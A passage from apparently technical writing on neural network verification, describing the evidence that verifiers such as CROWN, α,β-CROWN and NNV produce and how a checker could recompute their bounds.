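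Different verifier families also produce different kinds of evidence. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes CROWN's evidence as a solution to a dual problem, which amounts to a set of weights like those in the example above. α,β-CROWN adds a list of regions that together cover the input set. In principle, a checker could use the saved slopes and multipliers to recompute the bound for each region without searching for them again. Tools that propagate sets through the network, such as NNV with its star sets, would need a checker for every set operation they use.
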